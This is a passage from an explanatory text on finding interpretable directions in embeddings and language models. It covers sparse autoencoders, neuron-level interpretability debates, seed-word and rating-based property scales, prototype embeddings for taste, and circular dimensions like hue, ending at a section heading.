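A sparse autoencoder learns a long list of directions, called a dictionary, and tries to rebuild each of the model's vectors from just a few of them. For a vector e, it computes

z = f(W_enc e + b_enc)

ê = W_dec z + b

The first line is the encoder. It turns e into a much longer list of numbers, z, and f sets most of them to zero. The second line is the decoder, which adds up the dictionary's directions in the amounts given by z. These directions are the columns of W_dec, each with a length of 1. In one common version, training minimises

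‖e − ê‖² + λ × (sum of the absolute values in z)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, and the second is a penalty that favours using few directions. In the example, the absolute values sum to 0.5 + 0.87 = 1.37 when B is stored with the plane's own axes, but only to 1 when the dictionary contains B's direction. The penalty therefore pushes training towards the directions of the three concepts. It also makes the values in z slightly too small. If only B is active, the best value for it is 1 − λ/2 rather than 1. Other versions drop the penalty and keep only the largest few values.

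This method can recover more directions than there are coordinates, which PCA and ICA can't. But it also has far more possible solutions, and different ones can fit the data almost equally well. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same Llama 3 8B data, changing only the random starting values. When two autoencoders each learned about 131,000 directions, only 30% of the directions appeared in both. Autoencoders that keep a fixed number of values varied more between runs than those that use the penalty.

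The size of the dictionary also affects what it contains. Suppose "jam" has the direction (1, 0) and "French" has (0, 1). Text about French jam then gives (1, 1), and the penalty, which sums the absolute values, is 2. A larger dictionary has room for a separate French jam direction, (0.71, 0.71), which reduces the penalty to 1.41. Splitting "jam" into several kinds can therefore lower the penalty even if the model only combines two simpler concepts. Patrick Leask and colleagues found evidence of this in 2025 by training a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of the first. It split a direction for "Einstein" into directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A sparse dictionary can still be useful if it varies in these ways, but we can't treat it as the list of concepts that the model uses.

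High scores for interpretability and reconstruction are not enough to show that a sparse autoencoder has recovered what a model learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that sparse autoencoders got similar scores on trained transformers and on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing.

### A test on satellite data

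Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used this kind of control when comparing sparse autoencoders with older methods. They studied two models that turn a year of satellite data for each 10-metre square of land into an embedding. One, AlphaEarth, gives each square 64 coordinates. The sparse autoencoders learned dictionaries of 1,024 directions, with an average of 16 active per square. The older methods were PCA, ICA and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which builds vectors by adding parts, never subtracting them. The control was a sparse autoencoder with a fixed random dictionary, in which only the encoder was trained.

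The trained dictionaries reconstructed the embeddings better than every other method. On AlphaEarth, they left 2.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 22% for the random dictionary and 30% for the first 16 principal components. PCA has to use the same 16 directions everywhere, while a dictionary can use a different 16 for each square. This explains why even random directions beat PCA here, but not why the trained dictionary did so much better than the random one. Changing the starting values altered the variance explained by less than one percentage point, so reconstruction error is little help in choosing between dictionaries from different runs.

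The results for meaning are less encouraging. Benson and colleagues checked each feature against 20 groups of concepts from existing maps, such as water and cropland. The median AlphaEarth coordinate matched 12 groups, and the median principal component matched 9. In one trained dictionary, 88% of features matched at most one group, including 80% that matched none. The random dictionary did just as well, with 89% of its features matching at most one group.

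Sparsity is enough to produce this result. A feature counted as a match if it separated a concept from everything else with a score of at least 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A feature that is usually zero can reach 0.65 only if it is active on at least 30% of the squares where the concept occurs (0.5 + 0.3/2). With 16 of 1,024 features active at a time, the average feature is active on 1.6% of all squares, so it rarely matches any concept. The dictionary features that did match a concept were more specific than the coordinates but worse at detecting it, with an average score of 0.75 against 0.84 for the coordinates.

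The results for spatial scale were similar. The typical coordinate changed over about 1,240 kilometres, and components from PCA, ICA and NMF changed over 200 to 270. Features of the trained dictionaries changed over 20 to 33 kilometres, and those of the random dictionary fell within the same range, at 23. The leading trained features were pieces of the leading principal components, each covering one region of the world. Learning a dictionary helped to compress these embeddings, but most of the apparent gain in clarity came from sparsity alone.

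### Small circuits of neurons

If dictionaries are unstable and only approximate the model, neurons become more attractive, provided that people can understand them. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) first asked how many neurons a model needs for a simple task. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentence openings such as "The parents", which should be followed by "are", and "The parent", which should be followed by "is". They used 300 pairs of sentences to rank the neurons by their effect on the choice of verb, and 40 new pairs to test the ranking. If a circuit is good, the model should still choose the correct verb when every neuron outside the circuit is set to its average value, but lose this ability when the neurons inside the circuit are set to their averages instead.

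About 200 neurons came close to passing both tests perfectly, which is as few as the sparse autoencoders needed. Earlier work had favoured sparse autoencoders partly because it compared them with the wrong coordinates, those of the block's output after the model has added the neurons' output vectors together. No nonlinear function acts separately on those coordinates, and circuits built from them were about 100 times larger than circuits built from the neurons' activations. This difference is a much stronger sign that the axes matter than anything we saw for word2vec, because both sets of coordinates belong to the same step of the same model.

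A circuit can be small even if its neurons each have more than one meaning. A neuron that helps to make verbs plural may do something unrelated when the model processes a recipe. However, Arora and colleagues found some neurons with recognisable functions, such as getting from a city to its state when the model had to name the state's capital. Changing the activations of these neurons changed the model's answer.

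### A second look at the cat-and-car neuron

Cammarata, who had helped make the cat-and-car neuron famous, went much further in October 2026. The essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, written at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers had misread this neuron, the best-known evidence for superposition, and that it responds to a V shape shared by the face of a cat and the front of a car. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames, while round shapes push it in the opposite direction. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds pool tables and reports that a dobermann's face doesn't activate it.

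These extra cases matter because people can invent a theme for almost any list, including the top words on a coordinate. A V shape also predicts which other images should and shouldn't activate the neuron. Still, the neuron does respond to both cats and cars. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make this clear. A later layer that relied on this neuron alone couldn't distinguish cats from cars.

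Cammarata also re-examined the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition. In that circuit, the network seemed to spread a car feature across several dog neurons so that later layers could use it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron takes that combination as input. In terms of the three questions about meaning, a direction for cars existed among the dog neurons, but the network didn't use it.

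The best evidence in the essay comes from retraining InceptionV1. In the original, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After Cammarata improved the architecture, without changing the model's size or training data, 99–100% were. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions represented broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated things as they should have if a shortage of neurons caused polysemanticity. This counts against superposition as the explanation for polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1, though a language model has to represent many more concepts than an image classifier with a fixed list of categories.

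For language models, Cammarata proposes that neurons grow like branches during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responded mostly to "pr", but also to some encoded web addresses and Bengali text that contained "pr" words once decoded or translated. A neuron's history can show why such inputs belong together, though "do it yourself" would be hard to guess from knowing only that a neuron detects "iy".

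### How many neurons have one main job?

Cammarata's most quoted figure, from a preliminary audit of the open language model Qwen3-32B, is that about 90% of neuron poles had one main function, although many of these also responded to a few closely related things. About 7% had two related functions, and the remaining 2–4% were still unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

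| Model | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | neurons interpretable by the project's most generous measure | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 | about 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | neuron poles with one main job | about 90% |

In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the rise from 1.7% to 90% isn't a like-for-like comparison. The models, tools and criteria all differ. The comparison within GPT-2 XL that Hindustan Times reports at least keeps the model the same. With 500 neurons, sampling error would shift the 70% by only about four points either way, so it can't explain the difference, but a looser criterion could explain part of it.

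Counting poles instead of neurons also raises the figure, because a neuron that responds to one thing when positive and to something unrelated when negative counts as two poles with one job each. Even if we allow a neuron two unrelated jobs, only 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9) would have one main job at each pole, assuming the poles are independent.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose. According to IBTimes UK, several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to Nanda, who called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Hindustan Times reports that Nanda also worries that understanding some of what a neuron does can't guarantee a complete picture. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a harmful plan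 when it is active together with another neuron.

Cammarata concedes much of the first point, writing that the share depends on how far down one counts weak activations and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its activations that had seemed unrelated occurred where the next word was "boat", which the tool had missed because it used only earlier text. Cammarata regards the share as a rough guide and thinks it matters more why a neuron groups things together.

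That reply works if the aim is to explain how the network learned, but it is less satisfying for someone who wants to know what an active neuron means in a particular sentence. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several criteria researchers use to decide whether a neuron has a single meaning. The neuron might respond to a coherent set of inputs, detect one concept reliably, have a short description, play one causal role, or be hard to split into smaller parts. A neuron can meet one criterion and fail another. For example, the "iy" neuron has a coherent history, but its activity would be hard to predict from a short description.

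### Predicting what a neuron will do

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's companion paper of 10 November, replaces the "one main job" standard with tests that a description can fail. The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model divided into many groups of neurons called experts, only a few of which work on each piece of text. They first set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero at every step, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. We can therefore leave most weak activations out of an explanation without losing much performance.

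They then traced which earlier neurons activated a given neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped these patterns into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. For instance, one neuron responds to Colorado and has a rare second mode for tornadoes. The analysis includes baselines that use random directions, a control that the tests of word2vec's coordinates lacked. A random direction mixes many neurons, so if neurons are special, it should be harder to sort into a few modes.

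AI agents also wrote descriptions of the neurons, and Tigges and colleagues tested these in three ways:

1. A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
2. A model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations word by word. Putting the simulated values in place of the real ones repaired 73% of the damage that removing the neuron had done, measured against the most that could be repaired.
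3. A model used the description to write new text, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

The first test is fairly easy, because the description "Colorado" would distinguish most of the relevant passages from random text even without mentioning tornadoes. The second is more demanding, because the description has to predict how strongly the neuron responds to each word, and errors in those predictions worsen the model's own performance. A result of 73% is good for a short description, but it leaves about a quarter of the damage unrepaired and covers only strong activations.

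The figure for weak activations comes from one model. A reply posted on 28 November, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), tested how far it generalises. It measured what share of their neurons 23 open models, from 270 million to 35 billion parameters, had to keep to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, still well above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues had kept. The number of neurons kept per token rose about twentyfold, so explaining one prediction means reading more neurons in a larger model.

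### What a neuron adds to the stream

Most of this work describes a neuron by the text that activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 23 November 2026) also examines the fixed vector that the neuron adds to the stream. Shone and Dunlap interpret these vectors with the J-lens, a tool that identifies the concepts a model is ready to put into words, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026).

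One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about the author of the Gospel of John. The two topics share the name "John", which is what the neuron adds. An automatic description of the text that activates the neuron doesn't include the name, so anyone who relied on that description would probably have classed the neuron as polysemantic.

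In the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Cammarata's 2–4% measures something different, so the two figures don't conflict. The 1% is low partly because a neuron can only add or subtract different amounts of the same vector, so it can't add "John" in one sentence and "Paris" in the next. But the vector itself could have been a mixture of "John" and "Paris", and the 1% is evidence that such mixtures are rare. The true share could be higher, because the J-lens may miss anything in the vector that the model would not put into words.

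Looking at outputs also helps with facts that no single neuron stores. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. A fact can therefore be spread over many neurons while each remains interpretable, although this spread had seemed to be a reason to stop studying individual neurons.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons chosen in this way were useful. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors to the stream steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

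## Directions for a chosen property: size, danger, sweetness

People usually try to interpret principal components, dictionary directions and neurons after finding them. We can also choose a property first and look for a direction that matches it. To compare animals by size, for example, we can look for one with small animals at one end and large animals at the other.

A program needs some information about what "size" means before it can find a direction for it. People can supply a few words, ordinary writing about the items, ratings or a short description. Each kind leads to a different method, which can fail in its own ways.

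### Seed words

The simplest method is the one that Grand and colleagues used for their size scale. It takes a few seed words for each end and projects every other word onto the difference between their averages:

d = (average of the high seeds) − (average of the low seeds)

position of word w = (w · d) / ‖d‖

Suppose a space with two coordinates has "large" at (5, 1) and "huge" at (7, −1), which average (6, 0). It has "small" at (2, −3) and "tiny" at (4, −5), which average (3, −4). Subtracting the second average from the first gives d = (3, 4), and its length, ‖d‖, is 5.

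| Animal | Vector | Position along d | Position using only "large" and "huge" |
|---|---|---|---|
| mouse | (0, 3) | (0 + 12) / 5 = 2.4 | 0 |
| horse | (5, 2) | (15 + 8) / 5 = 4.6 | 5 |
| whale | (4, 6) | (12 + 24) / 5 = 7.2 | 4 |

The positions along d put the animals in the right order, but they have no units. The whale is 2.6 above the horse and the horse is 2.2 above the mouse, but these gaps can't be converted to metres or kilograms. Treating the result as a ranking is safest.

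The last column shows why we need both ends of the scale. "Large" and "small" are both everyday adjectives for physical things, and the vector for "large" reflects what they share as well as size. Subtracting the vector for "small" removes the shared part. Without the subtraction, the horse comes out larger than the whale. Grand and colleagues found the same problem in a real embedding, where the median correlation with human ratings fell from 0.47 to 0.06 when they projected words onto only one end of each scale.

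### Where seed words work and where they fail

Grand and colleagues used three seed words for each end of a property's scale, such as "dangerous, deadly, threatening" and "safe, harmless, calm" for danger. Their main results come from GloVe vectors with 300 coordinates, trained on about 42 billion words of web text. They covered nine categories: animals, clothing, professions, weather, sports, mythological creatures, world cities, US states and first names. The 17 properties were age, excitement, cost, danger, gender, intelligence, indoor or outdoor location, political leaning, religiosity, size, speed, temperature, pleasantness, loudness, wealth, weight and wetness.

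Many possible pairings of a category with a property make little sense, such as first names by temperature, so they chose 56 and later dropped four on which the raters hardly agreed. For each pairing, 25 people rated the items on sliders from 0 to 100, with the seed words at the two ends. The correlation between these ratings and the embedding was above 0.5 for 25 of the remaining 52 pairings. The table gives the best and worst category for several properties.

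| Property | Best category | Worst category |
|---|---|---|
| gender | first names, 0.94 | animals, 0.70 |
| danger | weather, 0.79 | sports, 0.38 |
| wetness | animals, 0.79 | weather, 0.51 |
| size | mythological creatures, 0.70 | cities, 0.14 |
| intelligence | first names, 0.65 | animals, 0.08 |
| speed | animals, 0.36 | sports, 0.03 |
| cost | US states, 0.02 | cities, −0.15 |

The scales for gender and danger worked reasonably well in all six categories where Grand and colleagues tried them, but the scale for cost failed in all three of its categories. Disagreement between people isn't the main cause of the failures. When the researchers split the raters for each pairing into two groups, the groups' averages typically correlated at 0.94. Some failures are hard to predict. The scale for size ranked animals well (0.67), but the scale for weight didn't (0.07), although large animals are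 usually heavy. This may be partly because words like "heavy" and "light" also describe rain, traffic and lamps.

Even when a scale matches human ratings, it measures what people associate with a word, which may not be true of the thing the word refers to. The correlation of 0.65 for the intelligence of first names shows that the embedding reflects a stereotype the raters share, since names don't differ in intelligence. The size of a US state is a matter of fact, but the correlation there was only 0.35.

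A few extreme items could also produce a high correlation if the embedding separated whales from mice but ranked everything else at random. To check this, Grand and colleagues removed the ten items people had rated most extreme from the 32 pairings with statistically significant results. The median correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47, so the scales also order the less extreme items, though not as well. People also agreed a little less about those items.

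The results also depend on the embedding. The median correlation was 0.42 with BERT, 0.41 with fastText, 0.33 with word2vec and 0.26 with ELMo, an early model that, like BERT, uses context. Failing to find a property in one embedding therefore doesn't show that it is missing from others.

### Terms from reviews and photo tags

Seed words require someone to decide which properties to look for. In *Inducing semantic relations from conceptual spaces*, Derrac and Schockaert (2015) instead took candidate properties from what people had written about the items. They collected reviews of 15,000 films and 330 varieties of wine, and the tags on 22.8 million photographs of 1,383 types of place. They measured how strongly each term was associated with each item, calculated how different the items were, and used multidimensional scaling to turn the differences into a map.

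The axes of these maps had no clear meaning, so Derrac and Schockaert looked for a direction for each of thousands of terms. For "violent", they divided the films into those with the word somewhere in their reviews and those without it. A linear support vector machine, a standard program for separating two groups, then found the flat boundary that best divided them:

v · x + b = 0

The program learns a vector v and a number b. A film at position x on the map is on the "violent" side of the boundary if v · x + b is positive. Since v is perpendicular to the boundary and points toward the violent side, projecting the films onto v also ranks them from least to most violent.

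The labels are crude. A film counts as violent even if the only review that uses the word calls it "not violent at all", and the more reviews a film has, the more likely it is that any given word appears in one of them. The method relies on such errors averaging out over thousands of films.

Most terms don't correspond to a useful direction, so Derrac and Schockaert scored each boundary with Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

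kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two programs with almost the same accuracy can differ greatly in kappa. Suppose a term appears in the reviews of 10 out of 100 films. A program that always answers "no" is right 90% of the time, but its kappa is 0. A program that answers "yes" for 15 films, including 8 of the 10, is right 91% of the time. Chance agreement is 0.10 × 0.15 + 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.78, so its kappa is (0.91 − 0.78) / 0.22, or 0.59.

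To choose the main directions, Derrac and Schockaert kept terms with a kappa of at least 0.5 and started with the highest-scoring one. At each step they added the term whose direction was least similar to those already on the list. If the list contained only "scary", for example, they would add "romantic" before "creepy". They stopped when they had twice as many terms as the map had coordinates. They then assigned each remaining term with a kappa of at least 0.1 to the chosen term it most resembled, and averaged the directions in each group to get its final direction.

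These directions can't all be at right angles, because a space with 100 coordinates can have only 100 perpendicular directions and the method picks 200. If two directions have a cosine of 0.6, moving a film one unit along the first also moves it 0.6 units along the second. This suits properties that overlap, such as being scary and being violent. However, the selection rule treats an exact opposite, with a cosine of −1, as the least similar direction, so two of the chosen directions can be opposite ends of one dimension.

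The film directions include "horror movies", "touching", "predictable" and "political", along with "vhs", which picks out films old enough to have come out on videotape. The terms whose directions are closest to the direction from one film to another also describe how the two films differ. From *American History X* to *Alien*, the top terms are about spaceships and science fiction, while from *Star Trek* to *Alien* they are about horror.

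The results for wine were less successful. Derrac and Schockaert expected directions for tannin, body and acidity, which are among the first things a wine expert would mention. None of the directions they found matched these exactly, though the one for "dark fruits" correlated strongly with tannin. The terms describing the change from merlot to chardonnay were sensible, such as "yellow apples", but those for the change from pinot blanc to pinot gris included "really sure" and "low expectations".

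One reason is that there were only 330 wines. A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 implies that a flat boundary in a space with 200 coordinates can perfectly separate 330 points under almost any random yes-no labelling. With 100 coordinates, perfect separation is very unlikely, but a fairly good boundary is still easy to find. A high kappa on the wines used to find the boundary would therefore be poor evidence that a term has a direction. With 15,000 films, a boundary can't fit random labels nearly as well, so a high score is much stronger evidence.

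### Correcting a direction with human ratings

If we already have ratings for some words, we can look for the direction that reproduces them. Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, tried this with the ratings from Grand's experiments. For a direction f, they measured the error

J_f = sum over the rated words of (w · f − c × r − b)²

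where w is a word's vector and r is its average rating. The constants c and b convert ratings into positions, much as two constants convert Celsius into Fahrenheit.

This method hardly worked on its own. It fitted the training words perfectly, but on new words it put only 54% of pairs in the right order, compared with 64% for seed words. Erk and Apidianaki then shuffled the ratings, so that an ant might have the rating of a whale, and still found directions that fitted perfectly every time, as expected with at most 50 words to fit.

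They therefore combined the ratings with the seed direction d:

J = α × J_f + (1 − α) × (1 − cosine of f and d)

The second term keeps f close to the seed direction, and α sets the weight of the ratings. The best version also treats the seed words as rated words, with "huge" rated slightly above the largest animal and "tiny" slightly below the smallest. It raised the share of pairs in the right order from 64% to 80%. The gains were largest where the seed words had been least accurate. For sports by speed, the share rose from 46% to 78%, while for first names by gender it stayed at 87%.

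These figures probably exaggerate the improvement, because most of the pairs compare a new word with a training word. Suppose a direction fits the training words perfectly but puts every new word in the middle of the scale. It would get one of these pairs wrong only if the training word lies between the middle and the new word's true place, which happens a quarter of the time on average. It would therefore get 75% of these pairs right without containing any information about the new words, an advantage that a seed direction doesn't have.

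Erk and Apidianaki print two full rankings that allow a fairer comparison, using only pairs in which both words are new. For 13 animals ranked by size, the seed direction orders 49 of the 78 pairs correctly and the corrected direction orders 64. For 21 items of clothing ranked by wealth, the seed direction does better, with 166 of 210 pairs correct compared with 153. Two rankings are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that ratings don't always help.

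Results for formality and complexity support the same conclusion. Each property had more than 1,000 rated words, too many for a direction with 300 coordinates to fit perfectly. With GloVe, the corrected direction scored 69% for formality and 72% for complexity, slightly below the seed direction's 73% and 74%.

Ratings also allow predictions on the raters' own scale. A direction built from seed words can rank a tiger above a dolphin for danger, but it can't predict that people will give the tiger 4.9 out of 5. Erk and Apidianaki standardised the ratings to have a variance of 1, so guessing the average for every word would give a mean squared error of about 1. With GloVe, the corrected directions had a typical error of 0.7 for the properties of objects, which is better than guessing the average but far from precise.

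### Describing a very sweet food

Ratings are expensive, and a few seed words may be a poor guide to a property like sweetness. In *Extracting Conceptual Spaces from LLMs Using Prototype Embeddings*, Nitesh Kumar, Usashi Chatterjee and Steven Schockaert replace both with a description of an ideal example, or prototype. They embed the phrase "a very sweet food" and use its vector as the direction:

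sweetness of a banana = emb("food item banana") · emb("a very sweet food")

Here emb is the vector a large language model produces for a phrase. Adding "food item" helps with ambiguous words such as "orange", which could otherwise mean the colour.

This works poorly in an ordinary language model, because descriptions and names of foods lie in different parts of the space. Kumar and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. They used 123 properties that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had helped to generate. For "long river", the examples include the Nile, the Amazon and the Yangtze, and the contrasting descriptions are "short river", "polluted river", "dry river" and "small city". If c is the average vector of the examples, p₀ the vector of the right description and p₁ to p₄ those of the wrong ones, training minimises

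−log [ exp(p₀ · c / T) / (exp(p₀ · c / T) + … + exp(p₄ · c / T)) ]

where T is a constant, set to 0.25. The loss falls as the examples become more similar to the right description than to the wrong ones. The best version also trained the model to rank rocks, smells and pieces of music by their qualities. It saw no taste ratings before the test on taste.

The task was to pick which of two foods had more of a given taste, so guessing would score 50%. The table compares descriptions with pairwise prompting, which means asking the model directly whether one food is sweeter than another. All the results come from Llama 3 8B.

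| Taste | Description, before fine-tuning | Description, after | Pairwise prompting, before | Pairwise prompting, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sweet | 55.6% | 78.2% | 52.4% | 79.7% |
| salty | 57.6% | 79.1% | 52.6% | 71.5% |
| sour | 50.6% | 70.0% | 47.1% | 62.7% |
| bitter | 47.1% | 60.6% | 51.8% | 62.1% |
| umami | 62.1% | 72.9% | 51.2% | 63.5% |
| fatty | 48.2% | 75.0% | 52.4% | 72.1% |
| average | 53.5% | 72.6% | 51.2% | 68.6% |

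Each taste has 340 pairs, so differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance. With some other models, including the larger Mistral-Small-24B, pairwise prompting did slightly better than descriptions. Descriptions have a clearer advantage in speed, since they need only one vector per food and one for the phrase, while comparing all 590 foods in the dataset with one another would take 173,755 questions for each taste.

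For some properties, asking a stronger model directly is much more accurate. When comparing pairs of objects by size, the fine-tuned Llama model got 75.3% right with either method, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got 98.2% right without fine-tuning.

The score measures how similar a food's vector is to the vector for "a very sweet food". It is a number rather than just a rank, but it has no natural unit. Across the 590 foods, the scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.75 for sweetness, 0.62 for saltiness and only 0.28 for bitterness.

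Many of the mistakes come from single words in a food's name. The model rated coffee with sugar as far sweeter than people did, and it also overrated the saltiness of radish with salt and the fattiness of broccoli with cream. The direction evidently responds to the mention of sugar, salt or cream as well as to the taste of the whole food.

### Sweet or yellow?

A direction meant to capture one property may instead track something that tends to occur with it. Kumar and colleagues give the example of using "banana" as the only seed word for sweetness. The direction might then capture yellowness as well as sweetness, or instead of it.

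Suppose the first coordinate is sweetness and the second is yellowness, with banana at (3, 3) and cucumber at (0, 0). Subtracting cucumber from banana gives d = (3, 3). Projected onto d, a strawberry at (3, 0) and a lemon at (0, 3) both score 9 / 4.24 = 2.1, so they appear equally sweet. If we add strawberry to the sweet seeds and lemon to the others, the averages become (3, 1.5) and (0, 1.5). Their difference is (3, 0), so yellowness cancels out, and the strawberry scores 3 and the lemon 0.

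We can therefore remove an unwanted property by making it equally common at both ends, but only if we have thought of it. Using adjectives such as "sweet" instead of foods avoids the problem with bananas but can introduce others, because words can have several meanings. In Erk and Apidianaki's test, the mammoth ranked above the whale on the seed direction for size, perhaps because "mammoth" is also an adjective meaning huge.

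A scale can correlate well with ratings of one property and still measure another. If people's ratings of animals for size and danger correlate at 0.6, a scale that matched the danger ratings perfectly would also correlate at 0.6 with the size ratings. That isn't far below the 0.67 that Grand and colleagues found for their size scale. Their directions for different properties were nearly perpendicular on average, with a cosine of about 0.1, but animals' positions on two perpendicular scales can still rise together if the animals lie along a slanted line in the space.

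A better test uses animals that are large but harmless or small but dangerous. The size scale should put a manatee above a wasp, and it should still order animals by size among those that are equally dangerous. We can also check whether the scale predicts ratings of danger better than ratings of size, in which case it is mislabeled.

### When different seeds give different answers

Unstable seeds are a particular concern in research on social bias. According to *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022), researchers almost always use lists of seed words to measure bias in language models and texts. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 such lists from 18 widely cited papers. Some lists were themselves biased. One for domestic work included "mom", and one for unpleasantness included "divorce", "poverty" and "jail". Seven of the papers had reused seeds from earlier work, although a word can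 have different associations in a different collection of texts.

Antoniak and Mimno then took several published lists of words for women and measured how close each was to a set of unpleasant words. The lists gave similar results in embeddings trained on reviews of romance novels, but widely different results in embeddings trained on reviews of history books and biographies. A researcher could therefore reach a different conclusion about the same reviews by choosing a different list.

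They also proposed a check called coherence, which ranks the whole vocabulary along the direction and measures how far apart the two groups of seeds are on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Lists for career and family scored 0.93. Two lists of surnames meant to represent Black and white Americans scored 0.05, partly because both contained "Harris" and "Robinson".

A low score is a good reason to reject a pair of word lists, but a high score doesn't show that the direction between them has a meaning. Antoniak and Mimno also generated lists by picking a random word and adding its four nearest neighbours. They paired "mile, miles, yards, yard, feet" with "example, instance, purposes, explanation, shorthand", and the pair scored a perfect 1, though it is hard to think of a property that increases from the first list to the second.

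Even sensible pairs of seed words for the same property can give different directions. Grand and colleagues compared the direction from each pair with the average direction from the other eight pairs for that property, and the typical angle between them was almost 60 degrees. Averaging reduces the effect of any one pair, but it can't correct a bias that all the pairs share. Repeating the analysis with a second, independently chosen set of seeds would show how much the ranking depends on the choice of seeds.

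### Did the space already have the dimension?

When one of these methods finds a direction for size, the animals may already lie in order of size in the space, or the method may have produced the pattern itself. Which explanation is more likely depends largely on how much freedom the method had to fit the result.

| Starting point | What people supply | What the method returns | Useful control |
|---|---|---|---|
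| seed words | a few words for each end | a ranking | other seeds, and a rival property |
| terms in texts | reviews or tags | a yes-no boundary and a ranking | random labels, and items not used for training |
| ratings | scores for some of the words | positions on the raters' scale | shuffled ratings, and pairs of new words |
| descriptions | a phrase, and examples of other properties | a score without units | the same model before fine-tuning |

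Using seed words leaves the least freedom to fit the ratings, because Grand's size direction came from six words and not from the ratings. People chose which direction to examine, but its success in ranking 34 animals must come from the animals' positions in the space.

These rankings need a stronger baseline than chance. Grand and colleagues compared their results with shuffled labels, which rules out luck but not a simpler explanation such as how common the words are. Erk and Apidianaki ranked the same items by word frequency alone and got 58% of pairs right, compared with 64% for seed words. On average, seed words therefore add less than a comparison with guessing would suggest, though for gender they reach well over 80%. Directions between unrelated lists of words, like those that Antoniak and Mimno generated, would be another good baseline.

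A direction fitted to ratings should predict the ratings of new words better than directions fitted to shuffled ratings do.

The film and wine maps have a different problem, because the terms used as labels also helped determine the positions. Films whose reviews contain "violent" are slightly closer together on the map for that reason alone. The effect of one term among thousands is probably small, but we could measure it by leaving "violent" out when building the map and checking whether the direction remains.

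Unlike the other methods, fine-tuning changes the space. It raised the score on taste from 53.5% to 72.6% without using any taste ratings, so the improvement must draw on what the model had already learned about food. But this doesn't show that the original space had a direction for sweetness. When Kumar and colleagues left the model unchanged and only rotated the vectors of the descriptions to line up with those of the examples, the score was 54.6%, hardly better than with no alignment. Either the original space didn't arrange foods along a line by sweetness, or it did and the rotated description pointed the wrong way. Fitting a direction to the taste ratings of some foods in the unchanged model, then testing it on the others, would help to distinguish these explanations.

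## Dimensions that do not fit a straight line: hue and the days of the week

Size, danger and sweetness run from less to more, so a straight line can represent each of them, but hue runs in a circle, which no single direction can represent. Suppose red, yellow, green and blue lie a quarter-turn apart on a circle of radius 1 in the space. The table shows where they land when we project them onto the line from green to red, and onto the same line turned by 30 degrees.

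| Colour | Angle | Point | Position on the red–green line | Position on the turned line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0° | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.87 |
| yellow | 90° | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 |
| green | 180° | (−1, 0) | −1 | −0.87 |
| blue | 270° | (0, −1) | 0 | −0.5 |

On the red–green line, yellow and blue have the same position although they are opposites. The turned line separates the four colours, but an orange at 60 degrees has position 0.87, the same as red. Every line has this problem, because two colours at equal angles on either side of a line always have the same position on it.

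A property can therefore occupy more coordinates than it has dimensions. Hue is one quality dimension, specified by a single angle, but it takes two coordinates to represent. Storing the angle in one coordinate would not work well, because two nearly identical reds at 1 and 359 degrees would be 358 apart.

### The property, the curve and the plane

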